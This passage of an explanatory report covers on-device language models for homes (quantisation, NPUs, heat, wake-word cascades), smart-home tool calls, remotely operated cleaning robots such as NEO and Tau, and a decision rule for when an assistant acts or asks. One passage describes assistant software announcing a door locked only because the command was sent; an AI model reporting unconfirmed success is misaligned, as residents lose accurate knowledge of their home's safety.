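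Cai and colleagues used Qualcomm's own software to test the effect of rounding activations to 16-bit integers in two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2. Both versions generated text more than twice as fast and used less than half the energy per token. However, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by about 21 per cent for the 1-billion-weight version and 5 per cent for the 3-billion one. Zhang and colleagues reduce such losses by multiplying the activations by a matrix that spreads outliers across many values. They multiply the weights by a second matrix that cancels the first, so the product of activations and weights stays the same before rounding. Their method ran up to 15.1 per cent faster than the most accurate alternatives, with an average accuracy loss of 2.58 per cent.

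### Using fewer weights

Pruning removes weights that contribute little, but the device then has to record which weights are left, which reduces the saving. If software prunes half of a set of 4-bit weights and marks each position with one bit, the average storage per original weight falls from 4 bits to 3. Removing whole rows or layers avoids the need for this record but usually reduces accuracy more. Qu used pruning to train one network that contains several smaller ones, so that a device short of time or memory can switch to a sparser version without storing a second set of weights.

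Distillation trains a small network, the student, to copy a large one, the teacher. Suppose someone says "turn the lamp", and the teacher gives "off" a probability of 60 per cent, "on" 35 and "down" 5. Ordinary training would show the student only the word that actually followed. The teacher's percentages also show that "on" was a reasonable guess and "down" a poor one. Training adjusts the student to reduce

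loss = −Σ (teacher's probability × log of student's probability),

added up over the possible next tokens. Zou and colleagues credit distillation with bringing the smallest Llama 3.2 model to an accuracy comparable to that of larger ones. The student still has less room for facts than its teacher.

A mixture of experts keeps all its weights but uses only some of them for each token. This explains why Granite 4 Tiny Hybrid was the exception among the 25 models on the Raspberry Pi. It has 7 billion weights in a 4.2 GB file, yet it generated 2.5 tokens a second, about four times as fast as ordinary models of similar size. Ehsani and colleagues found the same with OLMoE, which also has about 7 billion weights and came second of eight models for both speed and energy. All the weights must still sit in memory, so this design helps devices with plenty of memory and little bandwidth, but not those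 short of memory.

### Neural processing units

A neural processing unit (NPU) is a section of a chip that multiplies large grids of low-precision numbers quickly and does little else. In Cai and colleagues' tests, the Xiaomi 15's NPU peaked at about 16 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The graphics processor reached about 2.5 trillion and the main processor less than 0.4 trillion.

This advantage helps most when a model reads a request. The chip can process all the request's tokens together, so it uses each weight hundreds of times after fetching it once, and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. When the model writes the answer, the chip uses each weight only once per token, so memory is the bottleneck again, and the NPU had lower memory bandwidth, measured at 39.7 GB/s.

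At the speeds Cai and colleagues measured for Qwen 2.5 1.5B on a OnePlus 15 phone, the NPU would read a 256-token request in about 0.2 seconds and the main processor in about 0.9. Writing a 100-token answer would take the NPU 4.3 seconds and the main processor 1.8. Reading on the NPU and writing on the main processor would be fastest, taking about two seconds in total if the handover took no time. With the 7-billion-weight Qwen model and rounded activations, however, the NPU was slightly faster at writing too.

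Zou and colleagues state that NPUs are much more energy-efficient than graphics processors, and that most commercial systems use them because of this. Cai and colleagues found that generating text on the NPU often took two to four times as much energy per token as the alternatives. Both can be right, because the saving seems to depend at least as much on the software and the rounding of activations as on the chip. On a Xiaomi 17, the NPU used 0.43 joules per token with Qualcomm's software and unrounded activations. With different software and rounded activations, it used 0.075, the lowest of the ten combinations they tried on that phone, but the model's perplexity was also the worst.

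The software can also fail. Two of the models produced near-gibberish, with perplexities above 1,000, in one program's NPU version, although the same quantised weights worked properly on the main and graphics processors. Cai and colleagues traced the fault to a read from the wrong part of memory. A maker who tests a model on a laptop and then ships it on an NPU could therefore sell an assistant that behaves differently from the one it tested.

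### What happens after the first few minutes

Cai and colleagues cooled their phones to below 28 °C before each test, so their figures are peak speeds. An assistant that works through a long job, or answers several people in a row, has to run on a warm chip. Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Inference at the Edge*, tested this on four machines running Qwen 2.5 1.5B at 4 bits. Each machine generated a long essay on consciousness 20 times, with one second between essays.

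| Machine | Peak, tokens a second | Settled speed | Power while running | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop with Nvidia RTX 4050, on battery | 138.9 | 131.7 | 34.1 W (graphics processor) | Graphics processor rose from 55 to 70 °C |
| iPhone 16 Pro | 40.5 | 23.7 | No reading available | System reported "Hot" from the 17th essay |
| Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra | 12.2 | 10.4 | 1.5 W (screen off) | Graphics processor reached 68.5 °C |
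| Raspberry Pi 5 with Hailo-10H NPU | 6.9 | 6.9 | 1.9 W (reported) | NPU stayed at or below 60 °C |

The iPhone lost over 40 per cent of its peak speed, most of it within the first few essays. The Raspberry Pi was the slowest, but its speed hardly varied, and Tummalapalli and colleagues recommend it for always-on background work. That recommendation depends on a doubtful power figure. They describe 1.9 watts as the draw of the whole system, but also list about 3.5 watts for the same system when idle. If the true figure is at least 3.5, each token uses at least 0.5 joules, nearly twice what they report, and a battery would last about half as long.

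Other comparisons between the rows are also imprecise, because Tummalapalli and colleagues tested one unit of each machine, the software differed, and the laptop's essays were three times as long as the Pi's. The Samsung phone took 91 seconds to read the request before writing anything, because they had set the software to process it in small pieces to keep the phone cool. Cai and colleagues ran the same model with the same software on a Xiaomi phone that has the same Qualcomm chip. At the reading speed they measured, that request would take about two seconds, so settings alone may account for most of the difference.

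Running slower is often a sensible response to heat. Zou and colleagues cite research finding that people read about 4.8 tokens a second on average and listen at about 3.3, so a phone that generates 40 is mostly producing heat without helping the user. In their stress test, a phone that started at 37 °C and ran at full speed generated 690 tokens in 40 seconds before reaching 42 °C. With the chip and memory slowed to an efficient setting, it generated 1,784 tokens in 165 seconds. Software that predicted the temperature and adjusted the speed in advance added another 28 per cent. The effect on the battery was smaller because the screen and the rest of the phone also draw power. Total energy use in everyday tasks fell by 4 to 11 per cent.

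This argument applies only when a person is reading the output. When an agent writes commands for a pharmacy's website, or drafts a plan that only software will use, nobody benefits from a comfortable reading pace, and slow generation delays the order.

### The always-on cascade

A device that listens all day can't run a language model on all the audio it picks up. Engineers therefore arrange networks in a cascade, where the one that needs the least computation runs all the time and each network's output determines whether the next one runs.

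The first model is a tiny detector. It takes a fraction of a second of sound, measures how much energy the sound has at each pitch, and outputs the estimated probability that somebody has just said the wake phrase. Such a network can be small enough to stay in the chip's own memory, which avoids the overhead of accessing main memory. If the probability passes a threshold, the device wakes a larger local model, which turns the speech into words and the words into a command. If the local model can't handle the request, the device sends it to a server.

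The arithmetic for the battery is

average power = detector's power + share of time awake × larger model's power.

The glasses with the 0.6 watt-hour battery might use a detector that draws 10 milliwatts and a local model that draws 1 watt. Forty ten-second requests over a 16-hour day would run the local model for 0.7 per cent of the time, adding about 7 milliwatts. The battery would then last about 35 hours, or less in practice because of the other parts. Ten false alarms an hour, each running the model for ten seconds, would add another 28 milliwatts and cut battery life to about 13 hours. Raising the detector's threshold, which the maker usually sets, prevents some false alarms but also makes the detector miss more real requests, so the wearer has to repeat them.

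Loading a model delays a device's first answer. Tummalapalli and colleagues' Raspberry Pi took nearly 12 seconds to load its model and begin answering. To respond at once, a device has to keep the model in memory, which leaves less room for other programs.

Lamouille and colleagues propose running the later stages as a cascade entirely inside the robot. Software converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares it with stored questions and documents. A close match returns a stored answer. A looser match goes to a small model along with the relevant text, and anything else goes to a larger local model. The system stores new answers for reuse.

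They haven't tested this design, and its obvious weakness is that similar questions can need different answers. "Can I take one tablet with wine?" and "Can I take two tablets with wine?" would probably count as a close match, but the answers may differ. The store would also repeat a wrong answer to everybody who asked something similar. This might be tolerable for a study robot, especially if a teacher checks the stored answers. A medicine cabinet would need much stricter matching, or no stored answers at all.

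### What the split decides for the user

Most products that use language models will probably divide the work between device and server. Tummalapalli and colleagues concluded that none of their four machines alone could offer both quick conversation and always-on operation. They suggest pairing an NPU for background work with a phone chip for short bursts, but a server can also handle the hard requests.

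Delay depends on the length of the answer. A five-token command such as "bedroom lamp off" would take the Raspberry Pi with its NPU about two seconds, judging by its reading time for a much longer request, while a 500-token explanation would take over a minute. Ehsani and colleagues cite guidelines according to which people notice delays above 200 milliseconds and lose the flow of a conversation after two or three seconds. By that standard, they judged models of up to about 3 billion weights usable for conversation on their phone, while those of 8 and 9 billion took well over ten seconds to finish. A server can generate long answers much faster, but every request has to cross the network first, so local processing is better suited to short commands.

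The clearest benefit of local processing is that it works without a connection. A local model can still switch on the heater when the broadband fails, provided the heater also accepts commands from within the home. It can draft an order for hay fever tablets but can't send it. If a product relies on a server for everything, a fault hundreds of miles away may stop the lights from responding.

Running a model on a server usually takes less of a device's energy than running it on the device. Zou and colleagues found that polishing a text on the phone at default settings used more than 138 per cent of the power the phone needed when a server did the work. Ehsani and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which using a server also saved device energy in most cases. Neither result includes the server's own electricity use, so they don't show which option is better for the environment.

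Nearly all these studies cite privacy as the reason for using local models, but none measured it. A model that runs on the phone can answer a request without sending it to the maker. The maker could still collect a log, and the pharmacy still learns what the family orders. In a cascade, data leaves the home only when a request goes to the server, but a false alarm can also trigger this and may send the words of a visitor who never agreed to it. Residents would need to know which requests leave the house, which is hard to tell when a cascade switches silently between models.

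Qu's scheme runs the network on the device but retrains it on a server, which sends back only the most important changes to the weights. This greatly reduces the data sent, but the assistant's behaviour can change overnight without anyone in the house choosing the change, even if every answer comes from the device.

Small models still make many mistakes, which limits what they can be trusted to decide. Lamouille and colleagues gave 25 models 1,050 multiple-choice questions from six subjects, each with four possible answers. One model scored zero because it broke the answer format, and the rest scored between 19 and 57 per cent. Guessing would score about 25, and experts average about 89 on the full test. Some of the lowest scores may also reflect trouble with the format, since guessing would rarely score so far below 25. Newer small models can beat older, larger ones. Qwen 3 scored 42 per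 cent with 0.6 billion weights, while Llama 3.2 scored 24 with 3 billion.

People may not notice how little a small model knows. Lamouille and colleagues also had a larger model, GPT-4o-mini, rate how well each of the 25 models taught, mostly on questions about gravity. It rated Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights highest, although that model scored 24 per cent on the knowledge test, no better than guessing. Five human raters who compared four of the models also ranked it first. The teaching test was narrow, with ten questions on mostly familiar topics, and the model may well explain gravity correctly. But a person who hears a clear, friendly explanation from it has little reason to suspect how weak it is on other subjects.

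It seems reasonable to let a small local model choose among a few reversible commands, particularly where ordinary software checks the result. If it confuses the bedroom lamp with the hall lamp, someone will notice and correct it. It is riskier to let the model handle a pharmacy's offer to substitute a double-strength children's painkiller, because a small model that misses the change in strength won't pass the question to a server either. The local software should therefore stop and ask a person whenever a medicine or its strength changes, whatever the model outputs.

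## How do assistants act in a home, and who steers them?

An assistant can act in a home by sending commands to devices or by moving a robot's body. When it sends commands to devices, the person speaking to it usually still steers. Robots can do far more of the housework, but in late 2026 company employees do much of the steering while watching the home through the robot's cameras.

### From a sentence to a locked door

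When someone says "dim the lights and lock up", software turns the speech into text and gives it to the language model with a list of the home's devices. Each entry has the device's name, room, current state and the commands it accepts. Without the list, the model would have no information about what the home contains and might address a device that doesn't exist. A long list slows down a small model on a weak chip, so some programs pass on only the entries that seem relevant, but the model can't lock a door whose entry they leave out.

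The model then writes structured calls, which are commands in a fixed format that ordinary software can read:

`set_brightness(device="bedroom_lamp", percent=30)`

`lock(device="front_door")`

The person never mentioned 30 per cent brightness or the front door. The model supplied both, much as the heating agent inferred an arrival time. The person would notice the wrong brightness at once, but could not see from bed whether the back door was still open.

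Ordinary software checks each call first. It confirms that the device exists, that the value is in range and that the person speaking is allowed to give the command. Many assistants require a spoken code to unlock a door but not to lock one. If the call passes, the software sends the command to the device, either directly or through the manufacturer's server.

Finally, the software reads the device's state again and returns it to the model as text. The lock might report that it is locked or jammed, or it might not respond. The assistant has grounds to announce that the door is locked only after this check confirms it. A program that skips the check can announce success just because the command was sent. Even a correct reading covers only what the sensor measures, so a simple lock will report "locked" if its bolt is extended while the door is open.

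### Alexa+ and Gemini for Home

Amazon launched Alexa+, the version of Alexa built on language models, in early 2025. Google began moving its home speakers from Google Assistant to Gemini for Home that autumn. Amazon's announcement described "experts", groups of tools and instructions for particular kinds of task. Some control home devices such as Philips Hue lamps and Roborock vacuum cleaners. Google promoted requests with exceptions, such as turning off every light except the bedroom's.

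Older assistants ran prepared commands, so "coffee machine on" did the same thing every morning. A language model composes a new call each time and can choose the wrong tool or get a detail of the format wrong. In December 2025, Jennifer Pattison Tuohy, who reviews smart-home products for The Verge, wrote that Alexa+ kept failing to run her coffee machine's routine and gave a different explanation almost every time. At about the same time, Ryan Whitwam of Ars Technica was using Gemini's summaries of his home camera footage, and one of them misidentified a dog entering the family room as a deer.

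Each of these reports describes one home a year ago, and both companies have changed their software since, so the reports can't establish a failure rate. But people tolerate very few failures from a light switch, and even a low rate is noticeable in a household that gives 30 commands a day. If 99 per cent of commands work, about two fail every week, and if 95 per cent work, ten or eleven do.

One remedy is to keep the prepared commands for simple requests and use the language model for everything else. Home Assistant, an open-source program for controlling homes, offers this as a setting. With it turned on, "bedroom lamp off" works as it did in 2014, with the person as operator. A request like "lock up" goes to the model, and the person has to check the result.

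### How a robot turns pictures into movements

A lamp accepts a few commands, but a robot that folds a towel has to set the positions of many joints many times a second. Nobody can list the right positions in advance because the towel lies differently each time. Most recent household robots therefore use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images, the current joint positions and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", and outputs a short sequence of movements.

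Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) showed that a language model can control a robot arm directly. Its developers started with a model trained on text and images, and divided the arm's possible movement along each axis into 256 steps. The model could then write a movement as a string of numbers, just as it writes a sentence. If a single command can move the hand up to 12.8 centimetres either way, each step is one millimetre.

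Generating movements one number at a time is slow, so later models produce them in batches. π0 (2024), a model from the company Physical Intelligence, outputs 50 movements at once, enough for one second on its faster robots. The robot carries out about half of them before the model processes a new camera image. Longer batches make motion smoother and need less computing, but the robot acts on an older image, so its arm keeps moving if a cat walks across the counter before the next one.

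Many systems split the job between a slow planner and a fast controller. In Helix, which the robot maker Figure introduced in 2025, a network of 7 billion weights interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second. It passes a summary, as a list of numbers, to a network of 80 million weights that adjusts the joints 200 times a second. Other planners send the controller written instructions. Given "clean the kitchen", the planner might write "pick up the plate", and the controller computes the movement.

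General language models may soon be able to plan a robot's tasks. According to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, OpenAI's Astra can control a robot arm from video, although OpenAI didn't design it for physical work. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, argues in the same article that by the time robots can reliably perform dexterous acts, the AI needed to chain them into complex tasks will already exist. If he is right, the main obstacle is reliable hand movement.

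### Learning from a person's movements

Robots learn most of their hand movements from demonstrations by teleoperation. A person at a distance, usually in a virtual-reality headset, moves the robot through a task while software records the images and the movements. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

loss = average of (network's movement − person's movement)².

This is the same procedure used to train a language model, with joint positions in place of words. Its weakness is that skilled people rarely make mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from one. If the robot grips a plate slightly too low, it may end up in a position that no demonstration covered, and its next movement is likely to be worse. Small errors also add up over a long task. A robot that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time will complete 20 steps in a row only about 67 per cent of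 the time. At 95 per cent per step, that falls to about 36 per cent.

Companies have two reasons to keep using remote operators. An operator who takes over when the robot is stuck fixes the immediate problem and also records the kind of recovery that ordinary demonstrations don't show.

An unfamiliar home is a harder test than a laboratory because the cupboards, handles and lighting all differ. RT-2 succeeded in about 62 per cent of trials with objects, backgrounds or surroundings it had not seen in training, compared with 32 per cent for its predecessor, but those trials were not in private homes. In 2025, Physical Intelligence tested π0.5, a successor to π0, in three real homes that were new to it, on jobs such as putting dishes in a sink and making a bed. It had trained on about 100 other locations, and in the company's comparison it did about as well as a version trained in the test homes.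 This is encouraging for use in new homes, but the main score was the share of steps completed, so a person may still need to finish a job on which the robot scored well.

Both results are old for this field. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, an assessment of robots in 2026, found that robots that mainly navigate, such as those that deliver food or move goods in warehouses, are in commercial use, but robots for most household and industrial tasks are not. The Hindustan Times article also points out that doing a job once for a camera is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years.

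### NEO and the scheduled expert

NEO, which is soft-bodied and about 168 centimetres tall, is the best-known humanoid robot that a household can order. Its maker, 1X, opened reservations in October 2025. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* gives the price as $20,000, or $499 a month, with a refundable $200 deposit.

1X intends its NEO robot to work by itself most of the time, but there is little early evidence that it can. The Wall Street Journal spent a day with NEO at the company's headquarters in October 2025, and SlashGear reports that the robot completed no tasks on its own. An operator in a headset controlled everything. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article from November 2026, describes what seems to be the same test. The robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell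 while closing the dishwasher. Bernt Børnich, who runs 1X, has said that NEO will do most tasks autonomously during 2026, though not very well at first.

The first owners' robots will do only basic chores on their own, and cooking is blocked altogether. If the robot doesn't know how to do something, such as prepare for a dinner party, the owner can book a session with an expert, a 1X employee in the United States who guides it through the job. The owner chooses the time and lets the expert in by voice or phone. Rings of light where the robot's ears would be change colour while the expert is connected. 1X promises to blur people in the picture and lets owners mark areas the robot may not enter. SMARTmania notes that blurring a face doesn't hide the letters on the table, and that a robot that may not enter the bathroom can't clean it.

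These arrangements leave the owner with a good deal of control. The expert can't connect at will, and an owner with a headset can steer the robot personally. 1X says NEO works without data sharing, but Børnich describes a kind of social contract in which people who buy it in 2026 supply data from their homes so the company can improve it. If an owner refuses, the robot may learn nothing from that home.

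It isn't clear that any customer has received one of 1X's home robots yet. When 1X (2026) announced full-scale production at its Californian factory in April, the robots were going to its own research laboratory and internal home tests, with customer shipments "planned for 2026". The company said it had sold out its first year's capacity of over 10,000 robots in five days, but a refundable $200 deposit is weak evidence that someone will pay $20,000. In November, SMARTmania was still writing about the first owners in the future tense, and it expected deliveries outside the United States in 2027 at the earliest.

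### Tau's cleaners and their pilots

Tau Robotics, a San Francisco company, sends robots to people's homes by minivan and collects them afterwards. It uses the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid 1.32 metres tall, modified for housework. MeNow's *Ces robots font le ménage chez de vrais clients*, a French article based on Tau's own documents, reports that the company usually drops off two robots with a supervisor.

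A person at a central location operates each robot. Maxam (2026) explains in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* that this operator decides when to let the robot do a task alone and when to take over. The Greek site Newsit's *Ρομπότ στο Σαν Φρανσίσκο κάνει σκούπισμα, σφουγγάρισμα και το σπίτι «λαμπίκο»* lists vacuuming, mopping and wiping surfaces among the tasks the robot can do alone. The robot needs an operator's help to load a dishwasher, make a bed, clean a toilet or scrub a bath. For these jobs, the operator acts out the movements, and sensors send them to the robot to copy.

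Even "vacuums by itself" needs qualifying. Cornelia Weinzierl, who co-founded Tau, says that the robot can already vacuum and mop without human help. Her co-founder Alexander Koch told the reporters of CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* in August that it doesn't know where to vacuum, and that mostly humans direct this. Both statements can be true, because moving a vacuum cleaner back and forth is a separate skill from noticing the crumbs under the table. The division of decisions during a visit looks roughly like this:

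| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which rooms the robots may enter | Customer, before the visit |
| What to do next, and whether the robot tries it alone | Remote operator |
| Where to vacuum | Mostly the remote operator |
| How to move while vacuuming, mopping or wiping | Software, with the operator watching |
| How to move while making a bed or cleaning a toilet | Remote operator |
| When to stop early | Anyone in the home, or the operator |

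The customer supervises fairly loosely, setting the goal and ending the visit if they choose. The robot and a person do hand tasks back and forth, which Feng and colleagues consider essential to collaboration, but that person is an employee in another building. An adult must still stay at home for the whole visit, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*.

One woman who hired a robot for an hour in August said it was slower than a human cleaner but she didn't have to redo any of its work, according to the Serbian site Kurir's *Počelo je, snimci obilaze svet*. A MarketWatch reporter who tested two robots in October found them fairly good at vacuuming, dusting and mopping, but poor at loading a dishwasher.

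Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) describes a worse start for the magazine's reporter. The robot struggled on the building's front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Weinzierl blamed heat, which had shut down the remote operator's equipment. The cleaning went better on a second visit, but the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. A fault in the operator's equipment was enough to stop the robot on the first visit, which shows how much the service depends on its operators.

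Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the idea is premature. He told CBS News that these machines are heavy, can fall, and may thrash around while getting up, so nobody should let one near a small child. Koch responds that the operators watch for people coming too close and can make the robot lie down. Tau hopes to phase out the operators in 2028 or 2029, while Goldberg expects it to take another decade for robots to clean homes effectively.

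### What a visit costs, in money and footage

Reports conflict on whether Tau charges, but their dates resolve most of the disagreement. ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026) reported a price of $30 an hour on 31 July, when the service started, and CBS News repeated the figure in August. By 6 November, according to Newsroom America, the price was $60 for a weekly visit with two robots, or $100 for a single visit. Maxam still quoted $30 an hour in December, citing ABC's July report.

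TecnoAndroid, an Italian technology site, wrote in about early November that Tau's customers pay nothing. This is very unlikely, because customers paid both before and after that date. The site may have misread Tau's offer, in which footage helps pay for the cleaning, or confused Tau with Shift, which did clean a New York apartment for free to collect data. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) called Shift's offer "a diabolically creative way to sell privacy invasion" (EPIC, *Why an AI company cleaned my New York City apartment for free*, 2026).

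Tau charges its customers and also collects footage from their homes. Cameras on the robot's head and wrists record the entire visit, and depth sensors record the layout of the rooms, according to the company's privacy policy as reported in Euronews' *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (2026). The microphones are off. Tau uses the recordings to train its models and keeps them indefinitely unless the customer asks it to delete them.

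The Gadgeteer (2026) found further conditions in the terms. Customers grant a perpetual licence to the footage, and closing their account doesn't end it. Tau doesn't blur faces. It will delete recordings on request, but it can't remove what a model has already learned from them. Tau promises not to use facial recognition or sell the data, and the live picture goes only to an operator station in its own building.

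Bedrooms and bathrooms are off limits unless the customer chooses otherwise when booking, so a customer who wants the toilet cleaned must allow cameras in the bathroom. TecnoAndroid adds that nobody can switch the cameras off during the work, so customers can stop the recording only by ending the cleaning. The footage may also include visitors and children, who didn't sign the terms.

Tau's operation is still tiny. TecnoAndroid counted eight robots that had done nearly 100 cleanings in about 160 hours, or about 20 hours per robot. Weinzierl spoke of a couple of hundred cleanings at about the same time, so TecnoAndroid's figures may be older. Each robot costs $50,000 to make, according to CBS News. At $30 an hour, it would need almost 1,700 hours to earn that back, even if the operator and the minivan cost nothing. For now, the recordings are probably worth more to Tau than the fees.

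Gatsby, another San Francisco service, charges $150 for a clean of any size. Gatsby says, according to Fox News, that its robots do routine work autonomously and that people handle harder tasks by remote control. It hasn't said how much of a typical three-hour visit is done each way. It also claims that a robot cleaned a customer's entire apartment "on its own," which on closer reading means that no human cleaner was physically there.

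### How many robots can one person look after?

A robot that needs its own operator saves the household work but doesn't save labour overall. The best measure of progress is therefore how many robots one person can handle. If each robot needs help for a fraction f of the time, then on average

robots per operator ≤ 1 ÷ f.

With f at 0.2, one operator can serve at most five robots. In practice the number is lower because requests coincide. If the five robots need help independently, two or more will need it at the same moment about 26 per cent of the time, and all but one of those will have to wait. With three robots, this happens about 10 per cent of the time.

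A company needs fewer operators if its robots share them. Tau wants to do 1,000 cleanings a week in San Francisco by 2027. If each cleaning takes two robots one hour and the visits are spread evenly over a 40-hour week, 50 robots will be at work at any moment. With one operator per robot, Tau would need 50 operators on duty. If the robots needed help a fifth of the time, they would need ten operators on average, and a pool of 14 would be enough to handle every request at once about 94 per cent of the time.

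Driverless taxis are much further along. In November 2023 Kyle Vogt, then head of Cruise, wrote that its cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 per cent of the time. At those rates, the formula gives a maximum of 25 to 50 cars per assistant. Cruise told CNBC that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, roughly as expected if some are held in reserve for busy moments. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Not all of those cars are on the road at once, so each assistant covers fewer than 43 active cars.

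The comparison somewhat favors the taxis, because their assistants do less. When a Waymo car meets a blocked lane, it sends a question to an assistant, who might suggest a way round, but the car's software does the steering. To make a bed, Tau's operator has to control every arm movement, which takes minutes of undivided attention. But a robot can usually wait in a kitchen without holding anyone up, while a stopped taxi blocks the street.

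f also depends on what counts as help. Tau's operators watch the robot while it vacuums alone, partly to keep it away from people. As long as someone has to watch it, f stays at 1 however well the robot vacuums. Going from one robot per operator to five therefore takes more than better bed-making, because the robot must also recognise by itself when a child has come into the room or when it is about to fail.

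### Why factories are easier

Barclays estimates that about 15,000 humanoid robots were deployed in 2025, 90 per cent of them in industry, according to CBS News. A factory can arrange its space for a robot, with a flat floor and every box in the same place, and give it one job for months.

Agility Robotics (2026) reports that its humanoid robot, Digit, has moved more than 100,000 totes (standard plastic crates) at a warehouse in Georgia under a contract that began in June 2024. That averages only about 120 a day. Digit is useful there because the totes are all much alike.

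The Swiss company Embodied AI (2026) put its factory robot on wheels because factory floors are flat and wheels are more stable than legs. A human operator controls the robot at the start of each new job, and the software learns from those demonstrations until the robot can do the job itself, typically within a month. The operator then stays available for unfamiliar situations. The company also reports that an earlier two-armed machine was 98 per cent reliable on a cable-handling task, for which the customer had asked for 90 per cent. These claims come from press releases, but the method is close to Tau's, which makes the difference in surroundings more informative.

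A robot that cleans one home for an hour a week gets 52 hours of practice in a year. In a factory, it would get the same amount in seven shifts, and the layout would not change between them. Tau can combine recordings from many homes, which should help with floors and worktops, but less with one family's overfilled dishwasher.

Households can do some of the arranging themselves, as owners of robot vacuum cleaners already do when they pick up cables and put chairs on tables. This makes the robot more reliable but gives residents a new chore, whose timing depends on the robot's needs.

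## When should an assistant act, ask or stay silent?

When someone comes home in the dark, a household assistant could turn on the hall light, ask whether they want it on, or do nothing. It could also unlock the front door as they walk up the path, but a mistake there would matter far more. The designer has to decide how likely the person must be to want something before the assistant does it unasked, and when a question is worth the interruption.

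*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives a rule for when an assistant should act, ask or stay silent. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the software can take the next step. Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, applied the rule in LookOut, a program that read each email its user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting. Its classifier had learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. Depending on the probability, LookOut filled in an appointment, asked whether the user wanted one, or waited.

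### The rule

The person either wants the action or doesn't, and the software either acts or doesn't, which makes four outcomes. Two differences between them matter. The benefit, B, is how much a person who wants the action gains if the software takes it. The cost, C, is how much a person who doesn't want it loses. If p is the probability that the person wants it, and doing nothing counts as zero, then

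value of acting = pB − (1 − p)C.

Acting beats silence when this is above zero, which means when

p > C ÷ (B + C).

If an unwanted action does as much harm as a wanted one does good, the software should act when the probability that the user wants the action is above 50 per cent. If an unwanted action does nine times as much harm, the threshold rises to 90 per cent.

Now suppose the software can also ask. A question costs k in time and attention, and for the moment the person always answers correctly. The software then acts only when the person wants it to, so

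value of asking = pB − k.

Asking is better than acting when (1 − p)C is more than k, that is, when the expected harm of an unwanted action outweighs the nuisance of the question. Asking is better than staying silent when pB is more than k. This gives two thresholds instead of one. Horvitz's own version is slightly more general, because it allows the nuisance of a question to be greater when the person has no interest in the subject.

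With the same benefit and the same nuisance, the hall light and the front door come out very differently:

| | Hall light | Front door |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit if wanted (B) | 1 | 1 |
| Cost if unwanted (C) | 0.5 | 99 |
| Cost of a question (k) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Act when p is | above 0.6 | above about 0.998 |
| Ask when p is | between 0.2 and 0.6 | between 0.2 and about 0.998 |
| Stay silent when p is | below 0.2 | below 0.2 |

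At a probability of 95 per cent, turning on the light is worth about 0.93 and asking first is worth 0.75, so the assistant should turn it on without asking. Asking before unlocking the door is also worth 0.75, but unlocking it without asking is worth −4.

If k is more than BC ÷ (B + C), asking is never the best choice, whatever the value of p. For the light, that limit is a third. If the person is on the phone and k is 0.4, the assistant should turn on the light when p is above a third and otherwise leave it off, without asking. For the door, the limit is 0.99, so asking is nearly always worth considering.

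The harm from acting or failing to act depends on the person's situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when someone is concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold for acting, and that failing to help does more harm when they are in a hurry, which lowers it. LookOut was also designed to reduce these harms. If it couldn't work out the day and time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. A household assistant might similarly turn the hall light on dimly. LookOut waited before offering help, and waited longer after long emails, because Horvitz had found that people wanted to finish reading first.

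### What the rule needs

The rule requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that when the software gives 90 per cent, the person wants the action about 90 per cent of the time. Suppose the software gives 99.9 per cent whenever it detects a resident's phone at the gate, but the resident wants the door unlocked on only 95 per cent of those occasions, perhaps because they sometimes stop to talk to a stranger. The software would unlock the door every time, at an average loss of 4. Checking such a high figure also takes a long time. Even if the software made no mistakes, it would need about 1,500 cases before anyone could be 95 per cent confident that its error rate was below 0.2 per cent, which would take about a year at four arrivals a day.

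Someone also has to decide how bad each outcome is, such as discomfort in the heating example, and the 99 in the table is only a judgement. LookOut came with default values, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly, which let them express the same preferences without assigning a number to each outcome. Similarly, a family could tell an assistant always to ask about the door.

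Sensors can miss what makes an action unwelcome. In *When Should an AI Act?*, Jung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) distinguish the observable scene from what it means to the person in it, since the same living room may be home to one person and a friend's home to another. Their model is conceptual and untested, but the problem is easy to recognise. A hall light that helps one resident find their keys may annoy another who has just got a baby to sleep, and the rule offers no way to decide whose benefit counts.

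The assumption that people answer correctly matters most for the door. Suppose a tired resident absent-mindedly approves one unwanted action in 20. The value of asking then falls to

pB − (1 − p)C ÷ 20 − k.

Allowing for mistaken approvals barely changes the threshold between silence and asking for the light, from 0.2 to 0.22, but raises it for the door from 0.2 to about 0.87. An assistant that puts the probability at 50 per cent should therefore keep the door locked without asking, because someone might say yes by mistake. Experiments would have to measure how often people approve things without reading them, but even a low rate makes confirmation a much weaker safeguard for dangerous actions than for harmless ones.

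### Robots that ask when several plans fit

A language model's probabilities are often poorly calibrated. A statistical method called conformal prediction partly addresses this problem. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it in KnowNo, a system that lets a robot ask when it has more than one plausible plan. In the paper's example, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal.

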